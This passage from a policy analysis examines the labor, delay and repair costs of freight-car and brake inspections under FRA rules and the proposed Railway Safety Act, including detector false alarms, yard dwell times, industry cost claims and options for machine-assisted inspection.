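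Repairs could take longer than the inspection. At the defect rate FRA found after carmen had inspected, about 22 of the 150 cars would leave with a defect. If a slower inspection found half of those and each repair took ten minutes, the repairs would add nearly two hours. An FRA inspector said Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC) brought in extra employees for repairs when FRA was on the property, but at other times worked outbound trains with as few as two people and didn't use its repair vehicle. It seems a little unfair to count repair time against the inspection, because the rules already require railroads to deal with those defects.

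### How false alarms change the result

The example train in the discussion of verification had 27,000 inspection points and about 32 alerts, 27 of them false. A reviewer at a desk who spends one minute on each alert needs about half an hour. Checking the same alerts beside the train takes longer, even without counting the walk between cars.

| False alarms as a share of sound points | Alerts per train | Desk review, 1 minute each | Check at the car, 3 minutes each |
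|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7 | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 0.1% | 32 | 32 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 1% | 274 | About 4½ hours | Nearly 14 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of about 0.54 percent, reviewing the alerts takes as many inspector-hours as inspecting every car for a minute. Above that rate, the reviews take more time than automation could save. The Canadian portal study provides a real comparison, although people, not software, examined the pictures. They reported 350 possible defects on 1,958 cars, or about 27 per 150-car train.

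A false alarm causes more delay if it stops a train on the main line. If the suspect car is in the middle of a 1.7-mile train, the conductor needs about 34 minutes to walk there and back, and other trains may be unable to pass meanwhile. Norfolk Southern therefore probably benefited a good deal from the 31 percent drop in its detector stops in 2025, though it hasn't given a dollar figure or said how many of the earlier stops were unnecessary.

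### Time in the yard

The Surface Transportation Board (STB), the federal agency that regulates railroads' rates and service, requires Class I railroads to report weekly how long cars spend in terminals (dwell time) and how many trains they are holding. It doesn't require them to report how much of the dwell time goes to inspection.

Dwell times are long and vary a lot. In late June 2026, cars spent an average of 22 hours in Chicago's yards, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Chicago Terminal Weekly Information* (2026). Averages for individual yards ranged from 15 hours at two yards to 36 at Canadian National's Markham yard. In the association's April report, the citywide average was 18 hours. BNSF cut dwell at Galesburg, Illinois, from 32 to 25 hours between December 2023 and December 2024, according to Gunnoe's *Terminal dwell is (mostly) down across Class I railroads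 as service recovery*.

A car that sits for 22 hours is mostly waiting for its next train. Section 215.13 lets railroads inspect cars before coupling them to the train, so carmen could do part of a longer inspection during that wait without causing delays. The brake test is harder to do early because it requires the assembled train.

BNSF cars spent an average of three fewer hours in terminals in 2025 than in 2024, according to Progressive Railroading's *BNSF touts 2025 as one of its best service years* (2026). Another two and a half hours per train would cancel most of that gain if none of the extra time fit into existing waits.

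Under STB's rules, the measure of on-time delivery excludes cars that a railroad marks as defective during the trip. This gives inspectors a small protection, because a car that a carman takes out of service doesn't count as late, although the rest of the train may still be late.

No single dollar value for an hour of train delay would be accurate. *Determining Freight Train Delay Costs on Railroad Lines in North America* explains that a railroad's costs vary greatly with the train's make-up and operating conditions, and that shippers bear separate costs for late cargo and extra inventory.

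### What relaxed brake tests save

FRA has estimated how much railroads save when it requires fewer brake tests, and these figures are the best guide to what inspections cost nationally.

| Change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Trains may stand off air for 24 hours instead of four | $46.4 million |
| Longer intervals between tests of single cars | $24.3 million |
| The whole 2020 brake rule | $71.6 million |
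| Proposed electronic brake records | $15 million to $31 million |

The off-air savings come from doing fewer tests, running locomotives less to keep cars supplied with air, and using less compressed air in yards. FRA also estimated about $14 million a year in benefits from lower emissions, but left them out of the total because they were uncertain. The whole rule would save railroads $503 million over ten years after discounting. That is only tens of millions a year, even though the rule let railroads across the country test brakes less often.

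The estimate for electronic brake records appears in a list of regulations that the Association of American Railroads (2025) wants the government to change. In the same list, the association asks FRA to let railroads combine detectors with fewer visual inspections of freight cars, locomotives and brakes. It says flexibility will reduce costs in each case but gives no amount.

Saving train time doesn't always save labor. BNSF's wheel-temperature waiver added about twice as many hours of repair work as it eliminated in inspection. BNSF still wanted to expand it, presumably because trains no longer had to stop partway through their trips and the repairs were useful.

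### Where the "billions" come from

FreightWaves reported in May 2026 that railroads and other businesses expected the Railway Safety Act to cost them billions, but it gave no breakdown. The Association of American Railroads criticized the act's costs the same day without giving a total. Its June fact sheet, *The Railway Safety Act* (2026), quotes a Washington Post opinion piece that puts the cost at $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, but only for placing sensors every 15 miles to detect overheated bearings. The fact sheet also cites 18 farm groups that object to expanded manual inspections, but gives no estimate of what those inspections would cost.

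In *The Wrong Track*, Stout (2026) traces the sensor estimate to a 2023 article by Michael Gorman in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine. The current bill came three years later. It lets railroads space the sensors 20 miles apart on lines with acoustic bearing detectors, or propose an alternative that is at least as safe. Either option could reduce the cost.

Stout reaches a much larger total by analogy. Positive train control, a system that automatically stops trains to prevent certain accidents, cost freight railroads $10 billion to $15 billion after Congress required it in 2008. Stout suggests that the Railway Safety Act's combined cost could rival that and uses $10 billion for a calculation of its benefits. But positive train control required new electronics on locomotives and along the track, so its price reveals very little about the cost of employing more carmen. (Stout works for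 the International Center for Law & Economics, which accepts money from companies on both sides of the issues it studies.)

The industry has also estimated the cost of the two-person crew requirement. A 2016 analysis by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which the association cites, estimated that railroads could save $264.7 million over ten years by gradually moving to one-person crews. Adding this to the sensor estimate gives roughly $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion over a decade, so "billions" is defensible, but none of that total is for inspections.

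The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, reached a lower figure for an earlier version. It estimated in *S. 576, Railway Safety Act of 2023* (2024) that the bill's requirements for private companies would together cost less than $198 million a year, which could still total almost $2 billion over ten years. CBO expected the sensors to cost tens of millions of dollars a year in rural areas, and noted that railroads had already announced plans to install hundreds of them.

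At $72 an hour, making an inspection two minutes longer adds $2.40 in labor per car. FRA counts about 1.6 million freight cars in service. If carmen inspected each one every two weeks, which is only a guess, the extra labor would cost roughly $100 million a year. If inspection time instead rose from the 44 seconds per car in FRA's records to the 98 seconds FRA observed, the extra labor would cost about $45 million a year. Train delays and repairs would add to these costs.

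Longer inspections could therefore account for a substantial part of the act's cost, and railroads have the data to calculate how much. But the 2026 bill would ban time limits without setting a minimum, so its cost would depend on how much longer carmen chose to spend on inspections.

### The cost of derailments and defects found late

Stout argues that the act could never prevent enough accidents to pay for itself. In a North Carolina study of FRA data, property damage averaged about $122,000 per rail incident and about $2.6 million per severe derailment. To recover $10 billion, the act would have to prevent about 80,000 ordinary incidents or nearly 4,000 severe derailments.

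This calculation depends on the borrowed $10 billion, but the method is also a problem for supporters of longer inspections. An inspection rule that cost $100 million a year would have to prevent about 38 severe derailments a year to pay for itself in property damage alone. Even at $45 million, it would have to prevent 17. Longer inspections seem unlikely to prevent that many, because few derailments in recent years had equipment causes that a carman could see.

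Property damage, however, leaves out most of the cost of the worst accidents. Norfolk Southern's cleanup at East Palestine and its settlement with residents cost more than $1.6 billion, over 600 times Stout's figure for a severe derailment. Preventing one accident of that size every 16 years would cover $100 million a year, but a longer inspection probably wouldn't have prevented the East Palestine accident.

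Ordinary defects found late also cost money. A car that breaks down on the main line can block every train behind it. Schlake, Barkan and Edwards (2011), in *Train delay and economic impact of in-service failures of railroad rolling stock*, used dispatching software to simulate such failures at different levels of traffic and severity. They found that the annual cost of the delays was substantial compared with the damage to track and equipment from derailments with mechanical causes. A carman who finds a stuck brake in the yard may delay the train by a few minutes but prevent hours of delay on the line. Stout's calculation doesn't include this benefit.

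Schlake and colleagues considered manual inspection inherently limited and wanted railroads to use wayside detectors to find worn parts before they fail, which is not the conclusion unions would prefer. The researchers' argument supports finding defects earlier, whether a person or a machine does it.

### Small railroads and yards without a QMI

Stout warns that the Railway Safety Act would burden small railroads, citing a study for Minnesota's transportation department. The study modeled detectors every 10, 15 and 20 miles on nearly 1,000 miles of track belonging to Class II and Class III railroads, the regional and short-line carriers. Operating costs exceeded the safety benefits in every case. But the act would require detector plans only from Class I railroads, so it wouldn't impose these costs on the railroads in the study.

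The act's inspection provisions also mostly spare small railroads. In the amendment text before Congress, the new inspection locations and the additional locomotive inspection apply to Class I railroads, but the ban on limiting inspection time covers every railroad. The Department of Transportation would audit a limited number of small railroads each year, none more than once in five years, and would exempt tourist lines.

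The lapsed Rail Worker and Community Safety Act would have been much harder on short lines, because only a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI) could have signed the brake record. At three minutes per car, a short line that sends out one 30-car train a day would need an hour and a half of inspection. A full-time QMI would cost about $150,000 a year at FRA's rate, or nearly $600 per train, for $108 worth of inspection. The QMI could spend the rest of the day repairing cars, which would also help meet the requirement that such work be their main job, but a very small railroad may not have enough cars to repair.

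Sharing one QMI among several yards would be cheaper but could delay trains. If the yards are an hour apart, a train that becomes ready just after the QMI leaves might wait half a day, whereas a trained conductor could test its brakes immediately.

Large railroads have made similar complaints. When CSX asked FRA to let it run certain trains more than 1,000 miles between brake tests, it said a "qualified person" might have to do some tests in place of a QMI. The carmen's union, BRC (2019), objected that its members are QMIs and already worked on those lines. Both claims could be true, because a carman may work on a route but not be at the right yard when the train arrives.

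### Saving time without losing the signature

Railroads could use machines to shorten the wait in several ways. In remote review, an inspector in an office studies pictures of every car before the train arrives. In inspection by exception, a carman checks only the cars the machine flagged. A railroad could also keep the full inspection and use the machine's alerts to direct carmen to suspect cars.

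The table applies these methods to the 150-car train. It assumes that the desk work is finished before the train arrives, that eight suspect parts need a three-minute check at the car, and that a full inspection takes one minute per car. The time for remote review is based on CPKC's figure of 72 pictures per car, at one second per picture.

| Method | Inspector-hours | Wait with two carmen | Main drawback |
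|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection, no machine | 2.5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | Carmen miss what they can't see |
| Remote review of all pictures, then a check of suspect cars | 4 | About 30 minutes | Nobody touches the other cars |
| Inspection by exception | 1.5 | About 30 minutes | Nobody looks for the machine's misses |
| Full inspection, with alerts to direct carmen | 3 | 1 hour 15 minutes | More labor than either check alone |

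Remote review saves train time but not labor. It would help most at yards without a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI), because one person in an office could review trains for many of them. Inspection by exception saves both train time and labor, but less than it might seem, because carmen still have to walk to the suspect cars. It takes more inspector-hours than looking at every car for 30 seconds.

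The Class I brake test reduces these savings further, because carmen have to walk the whole train for it even if office staff have already reviewed the pictures. A portal can save them some inspection time on that walk, but the railroad can't eliminate the walk without also replacing the brake test.

Directing carmen to suspect cars saves no inspection time, but it could shorten repairs. If an alert arrives hours before the train, the yard can have a brake shoe ready and someone available to fit it, or plan to leave the car out of the next train. The railroad could send alerts to repair planners but withhold them from the carmen until after the inspection, so that the inspection stays independent.

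Better records could save time as well. Under FRA's proposal, railroads would keep an electronic record of each car's brake tests and the distance it had traveled since the last one. A car with a valid record could go 2,500 miles between tests instead of 1,500. If every car in a train had one, the railroad could also add or remove several groups of cars without another test. A person would still have to test each car's brakes, but less often.
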